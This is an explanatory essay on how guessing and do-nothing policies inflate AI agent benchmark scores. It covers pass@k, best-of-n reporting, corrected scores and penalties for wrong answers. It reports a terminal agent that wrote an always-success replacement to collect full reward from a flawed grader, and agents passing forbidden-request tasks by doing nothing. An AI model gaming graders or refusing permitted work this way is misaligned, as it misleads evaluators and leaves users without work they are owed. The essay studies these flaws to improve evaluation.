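A developer can also run a do-nothing agent on each new task before adding it to the suite, and reject the task or repair the grader if the run passes. Developers usually pair this with a run of the reference solution, which has to pass. Together, the two runs check that the task is possible and that the starting state doesn't already count as success.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues used such runs to decide which official graders they could trust. Their system, Veritas, writes graders automatically, and they needed reliable verdicts to compare its graders with. They prepared attempts for which they knew the right verdict:

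| Suite | Should pass | Does nothing | Falls just short |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The reference patch | An empty patch | The reference patch with one added line missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science | The reference script | No commands | The script cut short, or its result with one output file corrupted |

The τ²-bench tasks were checked with attempts built from the reference solutions. Graders were then compared on a real agent's run, the same run without its last database change, and an empty run. When an official grader accepted a wrong attempt, this was treated as a defect in the grader, and its verdict was not used. Veritas applies a similar check to the graders it writes, and rewrites any new grader that accepts the untouched starting state.

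Attempts that fall just short of a correct solution aren't trivial policies, because producing them takes most of the work of solving the task. They test whether the grader detects a small mistake, and their scores don't belong in the chance floor.

The rule that a do-nothing run must fail is harder to apply to tasks with forbidden requests, because a grader that checks only the database can't distinguish an empty run from a proper refusal. The developer has to either give the grader the conversation or accept that a do-nothing run will pass and count that pass in the floor. Veritas gives its τ²-bench graders the messages as well as the database before and after the run, so they can require an actual refusal.

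A do-nothing agent is easy to run with current tools. Terminal-Bench now runs in Harbor, a framework by the same team. Each Harbor task consists of an instruction, a container and a test script. Developers add an agent by writing a short program with a setup step and a run step, and for a do-nothing agent the run step returns immediately. The same agent works on any suite in Harbor's format. Each container still has to start and each test script has to run, but there are no model calls to pay for.

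A task can pass this test and still reward a trivial answer. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the agent must work out how an existing program behaves and write a replacement. The program is supposed to check whether a software version meets a condition, such as being later than 2.0, but the supplied copy was broken and reported success for every query the agent tried, including obviously false ones. The agent noticed this and wrote a replacement that always reports success. It received full reward because the grader compares the replacement with the broken original.

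A do-nothing run would probably have failed this task because it leaves no replacement to test, so the task would have looked sound. A correct replacement would have lost marks on any false comparison among the tests. For tasks that ask for a program or a file, the set of policies therefore needs to include some that submit the smallest valid piece of work, such as a program that always reports success, a program that prints nothing, or a table with the right headings and no rows.

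## How repeated attempts raise the floor

An agent that tosses a coin on a yes/no question is right half the time. If it gets a second try and gives the other answer, one of its two answers is always right. A floor computed for one attempt is therefore too low for a benchmark that allows several.

Benchmarks combine repeated attempts in two main ways. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* pass. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to be reliable, whereas a programmer with good tests can throw away failed attempts. To estimate either one, an evaluator runs each task *R* times, counts the passes *c*, and looks at every possible group of *k* runs:

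pass@k = 1 − C(*R* − *c*, *k*) / C(*R*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*R*, *k*)

C(*R*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *R*. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three runs from ten. If four of the ten runs passed, 20 of those groups contain no passes and 4 contain only passes, so pass@3 is 83% and pass^3 is 3%. The suite's score is the average over its tasks.

These formulas treat the attempts as interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is valid when earlier attempts don't change the environment for later ones. If the first attempt cancels a booking and nobody resets the database, a second attempt could pass by doing nothing.

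### Guessing with and without repetition

Suppose each guess on a task is right with probability *g*. Then *k* independent guesses are all wrong with probability (1 − *g*)^*k*, so the floor for pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − *g*)^*k*.

A guesser that never repeats a wrong answer does better. With *n* equally likely answers, *k* different guesses include the right one with probability *k*/*n*, which reaches 1 when *k* = *n*.

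| Possible answers | Attempts | Independent guesses | A new answer each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% |

If some answers are more common than others, the second kind of guesser should try the most common ones first. Its score is then the combined share of the *k* most common answers.

The column that applies depends on what the agent knows. An agent that starts every attempt from scratch can't tell what it has already tried, so its guesses will repeat. An agent that can see its earlier answers, or just the number of the current attempt, can work through a list of answers. If the grader also replies "too high" or "too low", the agent can halve the range each time, and *k* attempts are enough for 2^*k* − 1 ordered answers. Three attempts are then enough to find any count from 0 to 5, while three different guesses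 without that feedback would include the right answer only half the time.

For a whole suite, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average. The invented airline suite had 50 ordinary requests, 20 yes/no questions, 10 five-answer questions and 20 forbidden requests. Three policies that do nothing on requests would score as follows:

| How the policy answers questions | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
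|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh random guess each time | 32% | 39% | 46% | 25% | 21% |
| A new answer each time, in random order | 32% | 44% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The same answer every time, with "yes" for yes/no | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Putting the average of 32% into the formula would give 1 − 0.68⁵, or 85%, which is far too high because no guess passes the 50 ordinary requests. The limit is 50%, the share of tasks that at least one trivial policy passes, and a single policy can reach it in five attempts.

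### When a rise in pass@k is not guessing

pass@k also rises for agents that don't guess. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on an average attempt, and its pass@5 was 52.9%. The floor for blind guessing is close to zero there even after five attempts, so most of the extra 18.5 points must come from attempts at writing a fix.

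The same rise would mean much less on a benchmark with short answers. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the average attempt, with 58.31%, and second on passing all 20, with 46.89%. Over 20 attempts, even a task that a guesser passes one time in ten has a floor of 88%, so a pass@20 above 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks can be guessed that often.

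### A consistency metric keeps degenerate answers

Requiring every attempt to pass quickly reduces the chance of passing by luck. An agent that guesses at random each time on a yes/no task passes all *k* attempts with probability 0.5^*k*, which is about 3% for five attempts. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options would be right in all ten trials about once in ten million times.

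An agent that always gives the same answer gets the same result on every attempt, so its score doesn't fall as *k* grows. The do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues ran on τ-bench's airline tasks scores 38% on pass^1, pass^8 or pass^100. Real agents score lower as *k* grows. GPT-4o was already below the do-nothing agent on one attempt, and its pass^k can only fall or stay level as *k* increases. A stricter test of reliability therefore makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison.

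GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts (pass^8). If its chance of passing had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time. The do-nothing agent's 6% could account for up to 6 of those 25 points.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1, so a perfectly consistent agent gets 1. The do-nothing agent would also get 1. Readers need the success rate alongside the ratio, but even the two together can't distinguish an agent that reliably solves tasks from one that repeats the same degenerate answer.

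*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analysis tasks where the right decision is to stop. On these, GPT-6 Astra had the same score for pass^3 and pass@3, so its result on each task was the same in all three attempts. An agent that judges each case well would be this consistent, but so would one that always stops. The benchmark also has tasks where the right decision is to carry on, which an agent that always stops would fail.

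Changing the task between attempts makes some constant answers equivalent to random guesses. On a multiple-choice question with five options, an agent that always picks the first option will be right every time or never. If the evaluator shuffles the options before each attempt, that agent has a one-in-five chance each time and will soon answer incorrectly. For a yes/no question, the evaluator would have to change the data instead.

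### Guessing against repeated sampling

In 2024, researchers reported large gains from sampling many answers to each problem. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH dataset with one attempt per problem, and 57% with 10,000 attempts. One interpretation was that repeated sampling could bring out hidden ability in small models.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested another explanation, that many correct answers are common numbers such as 2 or 1. They compared three ways of producing *k* answers to each problem:

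- sampling all *k* from a model
- listing the *k* most common answers in the training set, without looking at the problem
- sampling a few from a model, at most ten, and filling the rest from the list of common answers

Yona and colleagues used the same 128 MATH problems as the earlier work. With 1,000 answers per problem, the list alone solved 73%, more than Pythia-160M had solved with 10,000. Every Pythia model did worse than the list. They also read ten of the largest Pythia model's solutions that ended in the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine.

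Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model, solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples. Ten of its samples plus 990 common answers solved 91%. Yona and colleagues take this as support for their view that a model either knows the answer or can do little better than an informed guess. That view seems slightly too strong for this model, since using 990 more samples instead of the common answers solved about eight more of the 128 problems, although it required 100 times as many samples.

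The second test used factual questions about people, places and works. Given enough attempts, the list beat all four models. In the 2025 version of the paper, Yona and colleagues show that this result depended on the type of question. The training data had 52 different answers for one type and 9,608 for another. The list did better than the model they examined on the types with the fewest answers and worse on those with the most.

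The comparison favors the list because it never repeats an answer, while a model often does. That is the difference between *k*/*n* and 1 − (1 − *g*)^*k*. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that methods designed to produce more varied samples might beat the list by more. The list also uses the training answers, which a guesser might not have, but in the 2025 version, counting up from 1 did about as well until around 100 attempts.

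The models are now old, and MATH is no longer hard for leading models. But the 73% depends on the problems and their answers, so it would be the same today with 1,000 attempts.

### Later tests and proposed remedies

The question came up again in 2025 in a debate about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers. Trained models did better on one attempt, but the original (base) models caught up or overtook them with enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that the training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

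*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) argues that luck explains much of the high pass@k seen with many attempts. On one set of probability problems, the base model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts, but the test set contained only 30 different answers. Guessing uniformly at random among those 30 would reach 97% with 100 attempts.

One proposed metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Across five types of mathematics problem, the base model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. The best of the trained models solved 33.6% and 23.3%, respectively. Cover@τ excludes guesses only if τ is higher than the chance of guessing right. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions passes any threshold up to 0.5. A model that always gives the same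 answer has the same Cover@τ at every threshold above zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as successful only if the answer is correct and a second model judges the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model tested stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The judge makes this a better test of reasoning, but more attempts also give it more chances to approve bad reasoning. For example, if 5% of attempts reach the right answer by bad reasoning and the judge wrongly approves 5% of those, 0.25% of all attempts are wrongly counted as successes. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,024 attempts is 92%.

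A similar limit applies to an agent that retries until a grader accepts its work. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that resampling can't lower the grader's chance of accepting a wrong answer, which caps accuracy however many attempts the agent makes. If an agent solves a task properly in 10% of attempts and passes by luck in another 20%, two-thirds of its accepted answers will be lucky, regardless of how many attempts it is allowed.

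Other researchers leave out the tasks that are easiest to guess. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removes all multiple-choice problems before computing pass@k, which leaves 114 problems, and *INFUSER* (2026) also excludes purely multiple-choice sets. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead caps attempts at 32 so that the metric doesn't reward repeated guessing. That cap helps when there are thousands of possible answers, but if there are only ten, random guessing would still score 97%.

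### Reporting the best of several runs

An evaluator can also run the whole suite several times, perhaps with different prompts or agent set-ups, and report the best total. This raises the floor much less than pass@k does, because the successes must all come from the same run. On 50 yes/no tasks, an agent that answers by coin toss has an expected pass@10 of 99.9%, while the best of its ten runs scores about 61% on average.

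That 61% is the right comparison for an agent chosen as the best of ten. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give the formula. For *N* tasks and *m* independent random runs, let *F*(*j*) be the probability that one run passes at most *j* tasks. All *m* runs pass at most *j* with probability *F*(*j*)^*m*, so the best run passes exactly *j* with probability *F*(*j*)^*m* − *F*(*j* − 1)^*m*. The expected best score is

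(1/*N*) Σ *j* [*F*(*j*)^*m* − *F*(*j* − 1)^*m*], summed over *j* from 0 to *N*.

For 50 yes/no tasks, this gives:

| Random runs to choose from | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 58.2% |
| 10 | 60.8% |
| 20 | 63.1% |
| 100 | 67.6% |

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts and reports the best, which passed 30 of the 50 tasks. This is hardly evidence of skill, because the best of ten coin-tossing runs would pass at least 30 tasks 66% of the time. A single coin-tossing run would do so about 10% of the time, so the same score from a single attempt would be weak evidence. The best of ten coin-tossing runs would pass at least 35 tasks only about 3% of the time.

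Repeated attempts raise the floor less when a benchmark has more tasks. Yauney and Mimno find that the best of ten random runs scores about 57.5% on 100 yes/no tasks, but reaching that score on 1,000 tasks would take more than 10,000 runs.

One study tested six small language models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 prompts per task. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat the usual chance level, but 56 of those (22%) didn't beat the best score expected from the same number of random runs. The study deliberately used weak models and hard tasks. In its reanalysis of published results for stronger models, with ten prompts each, the share was only 3.3% on one group of tasks and 6.0% on another.

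The formula assumes that the random runs are independent. Ten prompts for the same model often produce similar answers, so a model that is guessing may gain less from having its best prompt chosen than the formula predicts. But a model that has learned which answer is more common can score above the formula's floor without doing the task. Testing the chosen prompt once on new tasks avoids the selection problem, so the ordinary one-run floor applies.

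Reporting only the best of several runs also inflates scores that are well above chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent built on Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, but its best run scored 26.4%. If a developer published only that run, the unchanged agent would appear to have improved by 2.5 points.

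### What an evaluator has to disclose

A reader can't work out these floors from a score and the number of tasks alone. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers on few-shot prompting from a 2023 conference. Three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times the evaluation data was used. Bjarnason and colleagues also find that papers on agents too rarely give the number of runs behind a pass@1 score.

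The floor depends on how the evaluator used the attempts:

| What the evaluator did | Floor for a guesser |
|---|---|
| Allowed *k* separate attempts and counted any pass | 1 − (1 − *g*)^*k* for each task, then averaged |
| Let the agent see its earlier answers | The combined share of the *k* most common answers |
| Also told it whether each answer was too high or too low | Up to 2^*k* − 1 ordered answers covered |
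| Required all *k* attempts to pass | The best constant policy's one-attempt score |
| Reported the best of *m* complete runs | The expected best of *m* random runs, or the best constant policy if that is higher |

An evaluator should state how many attempts each task allowed, what the agent learned between attempts, whether the environment was reset, and how many runs, prompts and set-ups, including discarded ones, the published result was chosen from. Publishing the result of every attempt on every task would let readers compute pass@k and pass^k themselves.

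The effects can also combine. If an agent gets two independent tries at each of 50 yes/no tasks, the floor is 75%. If its developer then reports the best of ten such runs, the expected reported score from random guessing is about 84%.

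## Subtracting the floor from an agent's score

A score of 60% means less on a suite where guessing scores 50% than on one where it scores 0%. The usual adjustment is the corrected score, which rescales the result so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect result stays 1. This correction assumes a simple model of how agents pass tasks, and it can be badly misleading when agents don't fit that model.

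### The know-or-guess model

Suppose an agent knows how to do a share *k* of the tasks and always passes those. On every other task it guesses, and a guess passes with probability *b*. Its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*.

Solving for *k* gives the corrected score:

*k* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

With *s* = 60% and *b* = 50%, *k* is 20%. Out of 100 tasks, the agent knew the answers to 20, guessed on the other 80 and got 40 of those right.

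Teachers have long used the same correction in another form. Putting *b* = 1/*n*, for a blind guess among *n* options, into the formula for a student with *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones gives

[*R* − *W*/(*n* − 1)] / (*R* + *W*).

For yes/no questions, this is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions. The agent above had 60 right and 40 wrong, so it again gets 20%.

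Subtracting the same floor from every agent's score, then rescaling so that a perfect score stays at 100%, can't change the agents' order on a single suite, because the corrected score always rises with the raw score. It does change how far apart they look. With a floor of 50%, raw scores of 60% and 80% become 20% and 60%. The correction can also change a ranking that averages scores across several suites with different floors.

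### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known argument about this kind of correction began in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May, he had forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favored tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the combined results:

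| Forecast | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, gives the same percentage.

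If always saying "no tornado" is the floor, Finley's corrected score is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −86%. Yet his forecasts clearly contained information. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings, and would have followed only about two of 100 warnings issued at random. Although his total was below the floor, his eight-hour forecasts for May beat it. He was right 550 times out of 558, and "no tornado" would have been right 544 times.

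The corrected score depends heavily on what counts as chance:

| Chance policy | Its accuracy (*b*) | Finley's corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each forecast | 50% | 93% |
| Forecast tornadoes at random, as often as Finley did | 94.7% | 36% |
| Always forecast "no tornado" | 98.2% | −86% |

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated the 36% in 1888. Meteorologists now call this measure the Heidke skill score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, describes the result as a 36% improvement over random chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two people agree when they label the same items, uses the same formula. In kappa, *b* is the agreement expected by chance if each person's label frequencies stay the same.

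Doolittle didn't recommend his own figure. He thought Finley was wrong to average two very different kinds of forecast, and that removing chance from such averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce separated the two kinds by imagining a forecaster who is infallible in a fraction *i* of cases and guesses at random in the rest. If each guess is "tornado" with probability *q*, the forecaster gives a warning before a fraction *i* + (1 − *i*)*q* of the tornadoes and on a fraction (1 − *i*)*q* of the occasions without one. Subtracting the second fraction from the first leaves *i*.

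In modern terms, this is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, and specificity is the share of tornado-free occasions on which the forecaster predicted none. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 52%. Always saying "no tornado", always saying "tornado", and tossing a coin all score 0, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a value for *b*.

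Peirce's measure has a weakness when the event is rare because, as CAWCR notes, it then depends mostly on sensitivity. With another 275 false alarms, Finley would have had nearly five times as many, but his score would have fallen by only 10 points.

### Rescaled scores in AI evaluation

AI researchers have used the same rescaling to compare results across tests. In 2015, DeepMind reported its Atari agent's scores on a scale where random play was 0% and a professional human games tester's score was 100%. Raw points can't be compared across games, and many of the games have no perfect score, so DeepMind used the human's score in place of a maximum. In 2024, Hugging Face adopted a similar scale for its Open LLM Leaderboard, with random guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100.

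*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that sometimes deliver nothing at all. It gives an agent millions of similar small jobs and a budget far too small to run a language model on each one, so the agent has to build something cheaper, such as a program or a small trained model. The three sets of jobs are extracting product details from shop listings, rating how relevant a product is to a search, and detecting text written by AI.

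If an agent leaves answers out, the grader fills the gaps with answers that carry no information. These are an empty string for product details, a random choice among the four relevance labels, and a confidence of 0.5 for AI detection. An agent that delivers nothing therefore scores the same as one that submits only such answers. The result for each set of jobs is then rescaled as

(*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*),

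where *b* is the score of the filler answers and *a* is the score of the correct ones. The overall result is the average of the three.

The filler scores 0 on product details and 0.5 on AI detection, and the published averages imply about 0.2 on relevance. These differences affect the ranking, as four of the ten models show:

| Model | Product details | Relevance | AI detection | Plain average | Rescaled average |
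|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.461 | 0.499 | 0.713 | 0.558 | 0.421 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.161 | 0.415 | 0.710 | 0.429 | 0.284 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.429 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.278 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.500 | 0.294 | 0.061 |

GLM 5.3 barely beat the filler at detecting AI text, but a plain average would still give it 0.516 for that task. Rescaling removes that credit and puts GLM 5.3 just behind Qwen 3.8 Flash. GPT 5.6 Sol failed to deliver the required file in four of its six runs, and its rescaled average of 0.061 reflects this better than its plain average of 0.294.

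But the filler may not be the best trivial policy. In about 37% of the product questions, the listing doesn't contain the requested detail, and the correct answer is a marker meaning "no value". If the scoring gives credit for those answers, an agent that always returns the marker would outscore one that always returns the empty string, and the floor for that set would be above 0.

### Two agents with the same score

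Zhu and colleagues compared a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks, with a do-nothing agent, which scored 38%. The corrected score is (0.35 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or −4.8%. Under the know-or-guess model, this would mean that GPT-4o had no skill at these tasks.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because in the model an agent falls back on the trivial policy whenever it doesn't know what to do. A real agent may instead make a wrong booking and fail a task that it would have passed by doing nothing. Two hypothetical agents show how much this can matter. They face 50 tasks, of which 19 are forbidden requests and 31 require a change to the database.

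| Agent | Forbidden requests passed (19) | Action tasks passed (31) | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0 |
| Acts on every request | 0 | 19 | 38% | 0 |

The agent that acts on every request completes 61% of the work that the airline wants done, while the other completes none. The corrected score uses only *s* and *b*, which are the same for both agents, so they get the same corrected score. Any other formula based on only those two numbers would also score them equally. To show the difference, the evaluator has to report the two kinds of task separately.

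Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is useful here too, but only for measuring whether an agent can tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. Sensitivity here is the share of permitted requests on which the agent acts, whether or not it succeeds, and specificity is the share of forbidden requests on which it holds back. An agent that always acts and an agent that never acts both score 0, as they should, because neither distinguishes between the two kinds of request. If the evaluator used the pass rate on action tasks as the sensitivity, the agent that always acts would score 61% + 0 − 1, or −39%, which is worse than the agent that never acts.

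The same measure applies to WebArena's unachievable tasks. GPT-4 with the hint correctly labeled 78% of them unachievable, but it also gave that label to 55% of the feasible tasks, so it scores 23% (78% − 55%).

The know-or-guess model also treats knowledge as all or nothing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks language models to choose between two candidates and uses separate questions to check what they know about each. Under the know-or-guess model, the error rate would be 0 when a language model knew both facts and 50% when it knew neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its "low" mode, chose wrongly 19% of the time when it had answered both separate questions correctly and 40% when it had answered only one correctly. In its "high" mode, the rates were 3% and 28%. A corrected score therefore can't be read literally as the share of tasks an agent knows how to do.

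Subtracting the floor is most defensible when a stuck agent guesses and a guess is about equally likely to succeed on every task. Four-option questions with shuffled options come close to this. For yes/no questions where one answer is much more common, sensitivity plus specificity minus one is a better score. If doing nothing passes some kinds of task and fails others, each kind needs its own pass rate.

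### When some tasks are easier to guess

Many suites contain tasks with different odds. Suppose the agent does *i* with probability *k*ᵢ by skill, and otherwise makes a guess that passes with probability *g*ᵢ. Subtracting the average floor from the total score then gives

Σ *k*ᵢ(1 − *g*ᵢ) / Σ (1 − *g*ᵢ).

The corrected score is a weighted average of the agent's skill, in which tasks that are easy to guess count for less. For example, a suite might have 25 yes/no questions and 25 open tasks that nobody can guess. An agent knows the answers to 80% of the questions and can do 20% of the open tasks, so its average skill is 50%. Its expected score is 55% and the floor is 25%, which gives a corrected score of 40%. This is lower than its average skill because the yes/no questions, where the agent is strong, count half as much as the open tasks.

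An evaluator who wants every task to count equally can correct each result before averaging. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores −*g*ᵢ/(1 − *g*ᵢ), so a wrong answer to a yes/no question scores −1 and a failed open task scores 0. In the example, this gives an expected average of 50%.

Correcting each task's score becomes unstable when guessing is very likely to succeed. If a guess passes 90% of the time, a single failure scores −9. If the fallback policy always passes a task, the formula divides by zero and the task provides no evidence of skill under this model, so the evaluator has to leave it out or repair it. *g*ᵢ must also be the chance of success before seeing the key.

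Item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use to analyse exams, estimates the odds of guessing from results instead of assuming them. Its three-parameter model gives the probability that a person or agent of ability θ passes a task as

*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*))).

Here *d* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the pass rate at very low ability. The equation has the same form as the know-or-guess model, except that the probability of knowing the answer rises smoothly with ability. If *c* is 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of knowing the answer and a 62.5% chance of passing.

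Estimating *c* for each task requires results from many weak test-takers, because strong ones rarely need to guess. A benchmark with results from a dozen leading agents has very little of this evidence. The model also assumes that more able test-takers are always more likely to pass. Forbidden requests can break this assumption by making the pass rate fall and then rise with ability, a pattern that no value of *c* can describe. An agent too weak to use the booking tools passes because it changes nothing, a better one makes the forbidden change and fails, and a still better one reads the policy and passes.

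### How much 50 tasks can show

An agent that passes 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. With a floor *b* of 38%, the corrected score is 35%. Dividing by 1 − *b* increases the standard error to 6.9/0.62, or 11.2 points, and widens the interval to about 14% to 57%.

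The correction increases the score's standard error and its distance from the floor by the same factor, so the evidence that the agent beats the floor is no weaker. But measuring a corrected score as precisely as a raw one takes 1/(1 − *b*)² times as many tasks, where *b* is the floor. That is 2.6 times as many for a floor of 38% and four times as many for 50%.

Negative corrected scores are common on small suites. On 50 yes/no tasks, an agent that tosses a coin will usually have a corrected score between −28% and 28%. Reporting negative scores as 0 would raise the average for coin-tossing agents from 0 to about 6%.

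These intervals treat the floor as a fixed number, but the agent and the trivial policy face the same tasks, so an evaluator can compare them task by task. Only tasks that one passes and the other fails help show which does better. If the two were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favor either one.

Three hypothetical agents all pass 30 of the 50 tasks, while a do-nothing agent passes the 19 forbidden requests:

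| Forbidden requests passed | Action tasks passed | Only the agent passes | Only the do-nothing agent passes | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 14 | 16 | 16 | 5 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 11% |

All three agents have the same corrected score, but the evidence that they would outscore a do-nothing agent ranges from strong to weak. It is weakest for the agent that completes the most work, because that agent also breaks the policy most often. The comparison tests whether an agent earns more points than the do-nothing agent, not whether it can do the tasks. The do-nothing agent passes none of the 31 action tasks, so the 25 passes on those tasks are strong evidence of skill.

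The same method works for comparing two real agents. Subtracting a shared floor makes the gap look bigger, but the uncertainty in their scores grows equally, so the difference is no more convincing.

### Penalising wrong answers

An evaluator can also discourage guessing in advance by taking points away for wrong answers. If a guess is right with probability *g* and a wrong answer costs *x* points, guessing earns *g* − (1 − *g*)*x* on average. Setting this to zero gives

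*x* = *g* / (1 − *g*).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point on a yes/no question, 1/3 with four options and 1/4 with five. If an agent answers every question, its average mark equals the corrected score. But the agent can now decline to answer, which earns 0 and avoids the risk of a penalty.

Deducting 1/3 of a point for each wrong answer removes the reward only for blind guesses. Someone who can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others will be right half the time and earn an average of 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/3), or 1/3 of a point. That may be fair in an exam, since ruling out options takes some knowledge, but in a benchmark an agent may be able to rule them out from the question's wording alone.

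*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this and other marking schemes from education on 31 language models. Negative marking ranked the models much as plain accuracy did. That is what the arithmetic predicts when models rarely decline to answer, as the stronger GPT models did. Some of the other schemes changed the ranking more, but they also change what a guesser earns. For questions with four options, the best blind guessing would give these averages:

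| Scheme | Rule | Guesser's share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 for a right answer | 25% |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/3 if wrong, 0 for declining | 0% |
| Elimination | The share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the right one goes too | 33% |
| Elimination with a penalty | 1/3 for each wrong option ruled out, −1 for the right one | 0% |
| Confidence marking | Up to 3 points if right, and up to 6 lost if wrong, depending on stated confidence | 8% |
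| Answer until correct | Fewer points for each extra try | 50% |

Answer-until-correct scoring best matched people's preferences among models in LLM Arena, a site where users vote on answers. It also doubles a blind guesser's score compared with plain accuracy. An evaluator who adopts a new marking scheme therefore has to compute a new floor for it.

Penalties don't solve the problem of the two airline agents. Deducting 19/31 of a point for each failure would bring the do-nothing agent's total to 19 − 31 × 19/31 = 0. The agent that acts on every request also has 19 passes and 31 failures, so it would also score 0. If the grader treated doing nothing on an action task as declining to answer, the do-nothing agent would keep its 38%.

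### Telling the model how sure it should be

Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have told candidates about the penalty for wrong answers so that they could decide when to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose doing the same for language models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong. Under that rule, a guess can't score worse than "I don't know", so a model developed to do well on benchmarks learns to guess when it is uncertain.

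They propose adding an instruction to each question to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). This is the same penalty as before with *t* in place of *g*, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. For 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

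*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a study of 11 leading models, includes in its prompts a 100-point penalty for wrong answers, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

A later version of the proposal, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, rewards declining instead of punishing mistakes. A right answer earns 1, declining earns *t*, and a wrong answer earns 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale. With a threshold of 0.75, all three give the model the same reason to answer or decline:

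| Scale | Right | Declines | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for mistakes | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for declining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gain or loss from answering | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

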